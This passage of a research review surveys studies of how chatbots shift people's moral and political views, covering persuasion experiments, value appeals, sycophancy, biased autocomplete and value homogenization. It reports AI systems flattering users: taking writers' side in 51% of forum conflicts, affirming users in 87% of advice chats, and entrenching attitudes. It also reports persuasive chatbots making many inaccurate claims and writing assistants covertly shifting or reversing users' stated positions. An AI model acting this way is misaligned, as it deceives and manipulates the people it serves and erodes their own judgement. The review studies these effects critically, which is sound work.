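A researcher could separate a change in values from a change in belief by asking Nadia about a new stadium that would also take money from home care. If the weight she gives home care had changed, she should become less keen on the stadium too. The researcher could also tell her that the chatbot's cost figure was wrong. If only her belief had changed, her support for free buses should return.

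Hackenburg's participants rated their agreement with political statements, and those ratings reflect both beliefs and weights. The importance of information in both large studies suggests that beliefs changed more than weights did. A result in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) suggests the same. The paper compared 15 versions of a persuasive conversation, and the versions participants said they learned more from tended to change their attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87.

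The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. Across eight persuasion strategies in a second study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18 and not statistically significant, though eight strategies are too few to rule out a real connection. If values guide what people do as well as what they say, this weak correlation is another reason not to treat a change in attitude as a change in values.

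Beliefs and weights are harder to separate in a person than in a formula. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested whether ChatGPT could persuade people with mistaken beliefs about economics to adopt the consensus view of academic economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants saw it as politically biased. People's political loyalties, which are partly moral, can therefore influence which facts they accept.

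### Appeals to what a person already values

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of trying to move people away from their initial view. One experiment, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration. Another, with 1,819, was about whether teachers should bring their own social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 either sent participants a generic message, sent them a message tailored to their background and views, argued with them for six turns, or conducted a six-turn "motivational interview". In the interview, it encouraged people to examine their own beliefs and experience, without offering new information or arguments.

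Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The motivational interview, which helped people reflect on what they already believed instead of giving them arguments, was often the least persuasive and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. However, six turns may be too few for a method that therapists use over a longer period.

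The result for conversation does not necessarily contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message. For a 3-point effect, a 41% increase is only 1.2 points, and Argyle and colleagues say their experiments could not reliably detect differences that small.

They also asked whether participants saw people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect, which is closer to a moral view than an opinion about visas is. Participants' opinions moved closer to those of their opponents, but in most conditions their respect for those opponents did not significantly increase. The exceptions were the two kinds of conversation about education, where the chatbot often used tolerance as one of its arguments. People can therefore become more alike in their opinions without becoming more tolerant of disagreement.

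Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tried to connect a policy to each person's values. They first surveyed American adults on how much they valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They then randomly assigned 2,877 people to a short conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. The chatbot had instructions to appeal to the values that mattered most to the person. For example, it might tell someone who valued loyalty about families who had stood by a transgender relative.

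Right after the conversation, participants felt 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale. Their agreement with statements supporting transgender rights was 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations higher than in the control group. Their willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, was 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations higher. The chatbot also had instructions to suggest such actions, which may help explain why willingness to act rose more than agreement.

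A week later, none of these effects was statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for dropout and for the number of tests. In the most heavily adjusted analysis, the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 to 0.04, while the effect on agreement was 0.09 both times. More than half of the participants did not return for the second survey, which made the estimates much less precise. The effect on agreement may have lasted, but too few people remained to confirm it.

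In-person deep canvassing has a better record. Crabtree and colleagues cite a study in which doorstep conversations with canvassers reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Their own experiment included no human canvassers, so the contrast may come from differences between the studies.

It is also unclear whether matching people's values mattered. The chatbot emphasized fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the person's own priorities. It used both of a person's top two concerns in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. Closer matches were associated with larger immediate gains in warmth, but the researchers did not randomize the match or include a generic chatbot for comparison.

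In this method, the chatbot takes a person's values as given and argues that a policy follows from them, so even a perfect match would not have changed anyone's values. Crabtree and colleagues used the moral questionnaire to guide the chatbot, not to measure its effect. Someone who came to support transgender rights out of loyalty to a relative would value loyalty as much as before, but apply it to a new case.

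### Kidney markets, and what people remember

Most of these follow-ups took place within a month. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, measured participants' opinions again one, seven and eighteen weeks after they discussed legal kidney markets or free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. The chatbot used utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments. Kidney markets are a useful test because people disagree about the facts, such as how many lives a market would save, and about whether anyone should be allowed to sell an organ.

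All four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. At seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had an effect, but some change remained at eighteen weeks when all the participants were analysed together. This does not prove that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments, just as Lyu's result did not prove that the two chatbots differed. In Hackenburg's experiments, facts were more persuasive than stories in the short term.

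In the thesis, people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument was unrelated to how much their attitudes changed. If this is right, some people may have kept a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. They would find it hard to reconsider that conclusion if one of the reasons turned out to be false.

### One value, two conclusions

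An appeal to values could also push people away from the position it supports. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported such a backfire effect in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked 336 Americans how defense spending should change, on a scale from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for a decrease, argued for an increase, or stayed neutral.

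Average ratings fell by 0.44 with the "decrease" chatbot and by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the "increase" chatbot. Only the "increase" chatbot's effect differed significantly from the neutral chatbot's. Since the neutral group's ratings also fell, most of the drop in the "decrease" group might have happened without any persuasion.

Wise and colleagues instructed both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism. One was to recommend lower deficits, and the other was to support essential spending and warn against excessive cuts. The researchers attribute the changes to the values the chatbots appealed to, but both chatbots appealed to the same value, so a difference in values cannot explain why their users moved in different directions.

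Participants also rated spending on areas such as schools, science and the environment, and the groups did not differ significantly in how these ratings changed. This comparison, a version of the stadium test, suggests that people changed their minds about defense and not about how much thrift matters, although a small change could go undetected in a sample of this size.

The evidence for backfire is weak. Among conservatives who talked with the "decrease" chatbot, 12 of 35 ended up wanting more defense spending. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked with the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. Among liberals who talked with the "increase" chatbot, the researchers counted 32 of 62 as cases of backfire, but those 32 had kept the same rating. Only 7 of the 62 (11%) moved in the opposite direction, compared with 9 of 68 (13%) with the neutral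 chatbot. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that persuasive chatbots will drive people apart through backfire.

### Does better information make moral views better?

The political findings probably also apply to moral views that depend on disputed facts. A person's view of assisted dying may depend on whether they believe safeguards protect vulnerable patients, and a chatbot can influence that belief just as it can one about the cost of free buses.

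The findings of the political studies apply less well to trolley problems, where people already have all the facts. People in trolley experiments still followed advice, even when it came without reasons, so something other than information must have influenced them. The political studies also don't show how easily a chatbot could change the weight a person gives to loyalty or fairness.

A moral view based on true beliefs is better in at least one respect than one based on false beliefs, so a change prompted by information can seem like an improvement. When ChatGPT corrects a misconception about economics, for instance, its users end up better informed. People who respond to facts also seem to be doing what a reasonable person should do.

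But the chatbots' most persuasive information was often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims in their experiments as accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims rated accurate from 78% to 62%. David Rand, an author of both large studies, told Science News that a chatbot that has to keep supplying facts will eventually run out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

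The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. A user would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five, but would have no easy way to tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

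False claims do not seem to explain why the chatbots were persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that more false ones made a chatbot more persuasive. Telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. These results are only partly reassuring, because if people respond to the number of claims and not to their truth, they will move towards a better view only when the chatbot happens to argue for one.

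Waldron reports Rand's point that arguments built on accurate claims can also "mislead by omission". A chatbot could give Nadia the true cost of free buses without mentioning that they would help nurses get to work. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two large studies, Lisa Argyle argues that the ideal of letting the better argument win works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The persuasive chatbots in these experiments argued for one side, whereas organizers of a deliberative poll give citizens balanced briefings before they discuss an issue.

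Even complete and accurate information improves only the factual part of a moral view. If Nadia had not cared whether old people were looked after, learning what the buses would really cost them would not have changed her mind.

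## What happens when the chatbot only helps a person think?

Most people who bring a moral question to a chatbot want to talk it through, not to have their mind changed, and nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade them. The conversation can still briefly change which values people put first, and a chatbot that agrees with everything can leave them surer of what they already believed. It is less clear whether people then act differently.

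### A thinking partner that takes no side

The persuasion studies measured opinions about policies and candidates, so they could not show whether people's values had changed. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured value priorities directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Three of the groups each talked with a different chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), and the fourth was a control group.

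Every participant completed three phases in about half an hour. In each phase they read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice to the poster and filled in a values questionnaire. All three dilemmas set a person's own interests against obligations to others. In one, someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. In another, a 23-year-old plans to move two hours away from home, where he provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability. In the third, an 18-year-old wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law.

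Only the second phase involved AI. Before writing their advice, participants in the three chat groups discussed the dilemma with their model for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action or argue for a value. Each conversation opened with the same prewritten message, which asked what was worth considering, so no participant began by revealing a preference that the model could flatter.

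The control group also read AI text, a fixed summary that combined answers from the same three models and restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The experiment therefore compares conversing with an AI to reading AI text, and doesn't show how either compares with thinking alone.

The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges 19 values in a circle so that values that tend to go together are neighbors and competing values are opposite each other. The circle has four parts: openness to change (such as freedom and novelty), self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), conservation (such as tradition and security) and self-transcendence (such as care for others). Participants read short descriptions of people and rate each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues split the 57 descriptions into three sets of 19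 and used a different set in each phase, so participants couldn't repeat answers they remembered.

Their main measure, personal focus, compares the first two parts of the circle with the last two:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each part's weight is the number of descriptions in it. Suppose Nadia's average ratings are 4.5 for openness, 4 for self-enhancement, 4.4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence. Her score is 30/7 − 47/10, or about −0.41, so she leans towards the social side, as all four groups did at the start. If a conversation raises her self-enhancement rating to 5 and changes nothing else, her score becomes 33/7 − 47/10, or about 0.01. She now rates the two sides almost equally, although she cares about other people as much as before.

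Similarly, personal focus in the experiment rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.37), compared with the control group. Most of the rise came from self-enhancement, while participants' own ratings of self-transcendence hardly fell. How much participants liked or trusted the model did not predict how much their personal focus changed.

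The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. The chat groups scored between 0.06 points below and 0.08 points above the control group, and none of these gaps was significant. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose personal focus rose slowly throughout the session. The rest came from the chat groups, whose personal focus fell back.

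An effect that disappears within minutes could still influence a decision, even though it doesn't change someone's lasting values, because people often consult a chatbot while making up their minds. For example, someone who accepts a job offer while the chat is still open has decided with temporarily altered priorities.

All three models moved people in nearly the same direction around Schwartz's circle, within about 10 degrees of one another. Rahman and colleagues think this is most likely because commercial models share the individualistic leanings of Western, educated and rich societies, which earlier research has found in the models' output. That is plausible, but the design allows a simpler explanation. The chat groups spent nearly four minutes longer on the second phase than the control group did, and they had to put their thoughts into words. Perhaps anyone who spends that long on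 a stranger's career starts to think more about success, whether they talk to a chatbot, talk to a friend or think alone. An experiment with a human thinking partner, or with extra time to reflect alone, could show which explanation is right.

People can shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. Right after the conversation, the distance between individual profiles and the group average had not changed significantly more in the chat groups than in the control group. The advice participants wrote did not detectably converge either.

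In the third phase, a difference did appear. Since the start, the distance had shrunk by 8% to 22% in the chat groups and grown by about 12% in the control group. People in the chat groups became more alike in how sharply they ranked their values, but not in which values they ranked highest. For example, two people may both put care for others above success, one by a little and the other by a lot, and this kind of difference shrank. This counts as mild homogenization, though about half of the contrast came from the widening in the control group. With only 50 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a small convergence in the rankings.

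### Trusted advice and unchanged donations

A conversation that makes people think more about their own success might also make them less generous. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested advice on a decision with money at stake. Each participant had a chance to win £97 and decided beforehand how much of it would go to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person, and they didn't instruct either kind of adviser to favor the charity.

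People rated the AI more rational than the human advisers (*d* = 0.98), more trustworthy (*d* = 0.92) and more convincing (*d* = 0.91). The AI also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation to the humans' 65, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

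This result leaves open whether AI advice affects generosity. The gap between the AI group and the group without advice was £4.60, and the reported statistics are compatible with anything from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1. Advice was also not the only difference between the groups. Before their conversations, people in the advice groups stated how much they were thinking of giving, while those without advice went straight to their final decision.

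The study shows that people can admire an adviser and still do roughly what they would have done anyway. It doesn't show that people can change their moral judgement without changing their conduct, because the ratings concerned the adviser, not how much one ought to give.

One reason may be that the AI suggested such modest donations. When the researchers put the decision to GPT-5.5 directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it had accommodated the person it was talking to. The instructions may also have influenced the amounts, since both kinds of adviser had read the same example of a woman who donated £47. A model's answer to a moral question in isolation can therefore be a poor guide to the advice it gives a person who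 already has a plan.

The AI explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. Such an adviser could leave the average donation unchanged by encouraging people to give what they already intended, whether that was a little or a lot. In the two advice groups, people's initial intentions accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. The lack of an effect on donations therefore doesn't show that people resist a chatbot's moral influence. A chatbot instructed to argue for giving the full £97 might have raised donations.

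### How agreement entrenches a view

Sycophancy pushes users toward whatever view they already lean to, unlike the persuasion in earlier experiments, which pushed them toward a fixed position. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, "or is it just me?" The user is likely to get an encouraging answer, and would also have got one by asking whether movies are getting shorter. When two people in a quarrel each consult a chatbot, the same tendency gives each of them the impression that an outsider has heard the case and taken their side.

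Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

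The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic or not. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic conditions.

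| Experiment | People | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its label significantly affected these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much, as in the experiments on trolley problems and everyday dilemmas. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants in the sycophantic condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the other condition. These letters are closer to real behaviour than ratings are, although they were written for an experiment and are not actual apologies.

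None of these experiments had a neutral condition, so they only compare flattery with criticism. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism softening people rather than flattery hardening them. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition is hard to build because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. This also suggests that an ordinary chatbot may entrench people just by helping them without objecting.

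Whether the hardening made people's views worse depends on who was at fault. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict at least provides a standard, and the flattered participants moved away from it. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologize, in which case the disapproving chatbot would have made their views worse. A better reason for concern is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view significantly less often. People who hear only about their own side are badly placed to judge a quarrel, even if they are right.

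Rathje, Ye and colleagues looked for the same effect in politics in three experiments with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). Hedrih describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o told to validate their view, one told to question it, or one given no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

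*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. Chatbots that disagreed made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These are small changes from one short conversation. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the effect may depend on how strongly a chatbot flatters.

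In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of flattery and facts. When the chatbots supplied one-sided facts, people who talked with the agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked with the disagreeing one. There was no such difference when the chatbots only validated or only objected, though praise made the conversations more enjoyable. This fits the large persuasion studies, where information also accounted for most of the effect, and it means that a polite, factual chatbot could entrench people's views without flattering them.

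If sycophantic chatbots make supporters and opponents of gun control more extreme by the same amount, opinions spread further apart but the average stays the same, as in the example of Ann and Eli.

The effect may grow over time. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. If friends come to seem like hard work compared with a chatbot, people may also hear fewer of their friends' objections.

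### Balanced, opposing and agreeing chatbots

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, then had them discuss it with one of three versions of GPT-3.5. The balanced version gave an argument for and an argument against whatever the person said, the opposing version always disagreed, and the agreeing version always agreed. Some 31% of people who talked to the balanced version changed their position, compared with 59% for the opposing version and 33% for the agreeing one.

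It is odd that 9 of the agreeing chatbot's 27 users (33%) changed their view, since the chatbot gave them no reason to. Song and colleagues counted any move between agreeing, disagreeing and having no clear stance, so a person who became unsure counted as changed. The study had no group without a chatbot, and perhaps a third of people would have changed by this measure after thinking about the question for five minutes, with or without a chatbot. If so, the opposing chatbot changed the minds of about another quarter of its users, and the balanced and agreeing chatbots changed hardly any.

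Even this is uncertain, because so few people took part. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The difference between the opposing and agreeing ones (16 of 27 people against 9 of 27) was not, although the paper's summary of its findings says it was.

Participants then discussed the same question with a person instructed to disagree with them at first. Those who had talked with the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with this person, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. So agreement from a chatbot does not always make people stubborn. Participants may have carried over the manner of their previous conversation.

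People trusted the opposing chatbot least. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people saw disagreeing chatbots as highly biased and agreeing ones as unbiased, and preferred the agreeing ones when they could choose. Researchers assign people a chatbot in an experiment, but at home people can leave one that argues with them, so everyday use probably involves more agreement than these studies do.

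### When the help is with writing

A person can also take on a view while writing, without discussing it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some received text suggestions as they wrote from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that the researchers had configured to favor one side. The suggestions changed both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

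Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended this to more plainly moral questions in two experiments with 2,582 people, released in 2024 as *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* and published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions and standardized testing in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants wrote short essays, some with an assistant that offered biased completions. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of those who had used the assistant had moved towards the position its suggestions favored, and most had not noticed that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

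Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments for the same side. Writing itself may contribute to this effect. Psychologists have long found that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do, and that after tailoring a message to an audience they come to believe what they wrote. Someone who accepts half a sentence against the death penalty and finishes it has, in a sense, made the argument themselves.

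*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people writing with an AI assistant tend to start by evaluating its suggestions instead of working out what they want to say. They feel in control because they can reject any suggestion, but the assistant has still set the agenda, since they can spend a whole session thinking about a topic while rejecting every sentence about it. In 1,290 writing sessions about social media, an assistant with a positive slant mostly suggested ideas such as global connection and access to news, while a critical one suggested addiction and bullying.

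Participants in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues also used words and ideas from their chatbot conversations in their advice. Their advice had more in common with what their own chatbot had written than with what the same model had written to someone else about the same dilemma. But how much a person borrowed did not explain how far their values moved, so borrowing may not have caused the shift.

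Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the change in their attitudes, although both methods can protect people against misinformation. It is harder to disown a sentence one has partly written than to reject a false claim after a warning.

The researchers gave these assistants a side, so the results show that autocomplete with a consistent leaning could shift moral views, not that ordinary autocomplete does. Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That assumes that the change lasts for the weeks until the election and that the people affected vote. The experiments measured attitudes straight after the essay, and neither the lottery donations nor the quickly fading value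 priorities suggest that an effect on votes can be assumed.

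## Are people's moral views becoming more alike?

Nobody has yet shown that chatbots are making people's moral views more alike. Different models share much of the same moral outlook, and some of it appears in what people write with a model's help. But there is little evidence that it also affects what people believe.

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that every stage of an LLM's training favors common patterns over rare ones. Hundreds of millions of people then use the same few models, pick up their phrasing and framing, and produce text that later models learn from. Books also spread uniform ideas, but in their view readers had to work those ideas into their own thinking, whereas an LLM supplies finished reasoning. They accept that some standardization helps people understand each other, but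 they fear that people will no longer hear from others of every opinion, which John Stuart Mill thought essential to knowing any subject.

The journal labeled the article opinion, and much of its evidence concerns writing style and creative ideas. In some of the experiments it cites, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with more ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has followed users long enough to learn how years of reliance on AI affect their thinking.

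Applied to moral views, the argument is that the models lean the same way, their leaning carries over into what people write, and people then come to believe what they wrote.

### Do the models share a moral outlook?

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used to measure sycophancy. In one dilemma, someone could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but had two children to think of. About 32 forum users had judged each dilemma and given reasons, so the researchers asked each model for a verdict and reasons the same number of times. They first had a model retell every post in neutral terms so that the tested models would be less likely to side with the writer or recall the original discussion.

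The models agreed with the forum when its members were nearly unanimous. When the forum was evenly split, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, so a typical GPT model would split about 84–16 on a dilemma that divided people 50–50. Combining all the models' answers reduced the gap only to about 30 points.

Most people would also give the same answer 32 times, so this consistency in a single model is unremarkable. It matters because millions of people can now consult that model, where they might once have asked millions of different friends. The combined result for the ten models is more informative, since ten human advisers would probably have disagreed more than the models did.

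The models' reasons were also narrower. The researchers sorted the reasons into 60 values. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's, and nine of the ten were the same for both. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models therefore rely on values that are also common among people, but seldom mention the rest, such as convenience or protection. This narrowness seems to be a default more than a fixed limit, because giving the models profiles of the values people use brought their verdicts much closer to the human ones.

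In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested which values AI models favor when values conflict. They took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 choose between two options in each, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o had already labeled each option with the main value behind it, and the researchers grouped these labels into growth, achievement, security and connection with others.

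They then calculated how often each value won. If a model chose growth over connection in 60 of the 100 dilemmas between them, growth's winning rate against connection would be 0.6. A value's overall score was its average winning rate against the other three. Connection scored lowest in all three models, and growth scored significantly higher.

This shows that the models lean the same way, but the researchers didn't compare the models' choices with human ones, so we can't tell whether the two differ. Someone who asks a friendship forum whether to end a friendship may have a good reason to end it, and human advisers might also favor ending it.

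Models also understate disagreement when they imitate people. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including their specialisms and where they had studied, and asked them to answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. The philosophers' real answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers.

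Part of that gap is expected. A profile contains only some of what shapes a person's views, so even an excellent guesser would give similar answers for philosophers with similar profiles, and those guesses would usually vary less than the philosophers' real answers. But the models' answers also showed specialists in a field agreeing with one another more than they really do, an error an excellent guesser would not make. The comparison is also uneven because the philosophers had left 81% of the questions unanswered. And since the models were imitating people, their answers don't show what views they would express in an ordinary conversation.

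LLMs make similar errors about whole countries. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, asked LLMs to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the estimates with surveys of 90,802 people. The estimates were better for Western societies than for others and especially poor for the Middle East, so someone in Cairo who asks such a model how the neighbors would judge a decision may get a poor answer. Their paper on this research, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, reports that GPT models overestimated how much people value care and underestimated how much they value purity. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the models also overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

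Other studies found the same Western tilt. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.82 between models' moral ratings and survey responses for Western regions, and 0.61 for the rest of the world. Having a local developer does not seem to remove the tilt. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires on morals and values, and found that US values persist in the Chinese models. Changing the language does not seem to remove the tilt either. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned a model in several languages and found that its answers varied, but not in a way that preserved the moral differences between countries.

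Models still differ from one another. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes a study in which models wrote about well-known people in six languages and then rated how favorable their own descriptions were. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that newer models give more varied information than older ones, though less varied than a web search. Uniformity is also not always a defect. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that training models to give more accurate and less toxic answers may also make those answers more alike.

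### Does the sameness reach what people write?

Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2026), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, tested what happens when a model rewrites people's arguments. They recruited 465 people in India and the US, some of whom wrote comments for Reddit discussions of same-sex marriage or Islam. GPT-4 then rewrote each comment to be constructive, which its instructions defined as respectful, fact-based, balanced and thoughtful. The instructions also stated the writer's country and stance. A smaller group of writers chose their own instructions. The researchers coded the resulting 336 pairs of comments for the values in Schwartz's theory, which Rahman and colleagues also used.

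Security, conformity and tradition fell from 35% of the values in the original comments to 18% in the rewritten ones. Universalism (equality and tolerance) and benevolence (the welfare of others) rose from 42% to 64%. These changes are shifts in the average, but the researchers' figures for same-sex marriage also show that differences between people shrank. The table compares opponents of same-sex marriage with everyone who commented on it.

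| Share of values expressed | Opponents, original | Everyone, original | Opponents, rewritten | Everyone, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 29.9% | 15.1% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| Conformity | 12.4% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Universalism | 16.9% | 31.0% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| Benevolence | 8.0% | 8.2% | 22.7% | 19.5% |

In their original comments, opponents appealed to tradition about twice as often as commenters in general, and to universalism about half as often. After the rewriting, their comments looked much like everyone else's.

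GPT-4 often changed the comments' positions along with their values. Of the comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam whose values it changed, 91% became more neutral or supportive. One Indian participant wrote that gay marriage should not be legal because it would harm the country's heritage and culture. The rewritten comment argued that legalization wouldn't necessarily affect either. GPT-4 made these changes even though its instructions included the writers' stances. The request for balance may explain some of them, but a respectful and balanced comment can still oppose same-sex marriage.

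Another 180 people then chose between original and rewritten comments by writers who shared their country and stance, without knowing which was which. Americans who supported same-sex marriage found the rewritten version closer to their values in 68% of comparisons. Those who opposed it preferred the original in only 57%, even though GPT-4 had often softened or reversed the argument. Opponents who chose the rewritten version may have liked its better wording, or their views may have been milder than the label "opponent" suggests.

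GPT-4 added benevolence to these comments, although the models tested by Chen and colleagues ranked connection with others last. A preference for personal freedom could explain both results. Those models were advising people about their own lives, where such a preference would lead them to encourage someone to pursue an ambition. GPT-4 was writing about how to treat a minority, where the same preference would lead it to encourage someone to let people marry whom they like. The prominence of autonomy in the results of Russo and colleagues and the rise in personal focus that Rahman and colleagues measured both fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

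Models newer than GPT-4 also change what people say. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then used a program that places similar texts close together to compare the meaning of the revisions.

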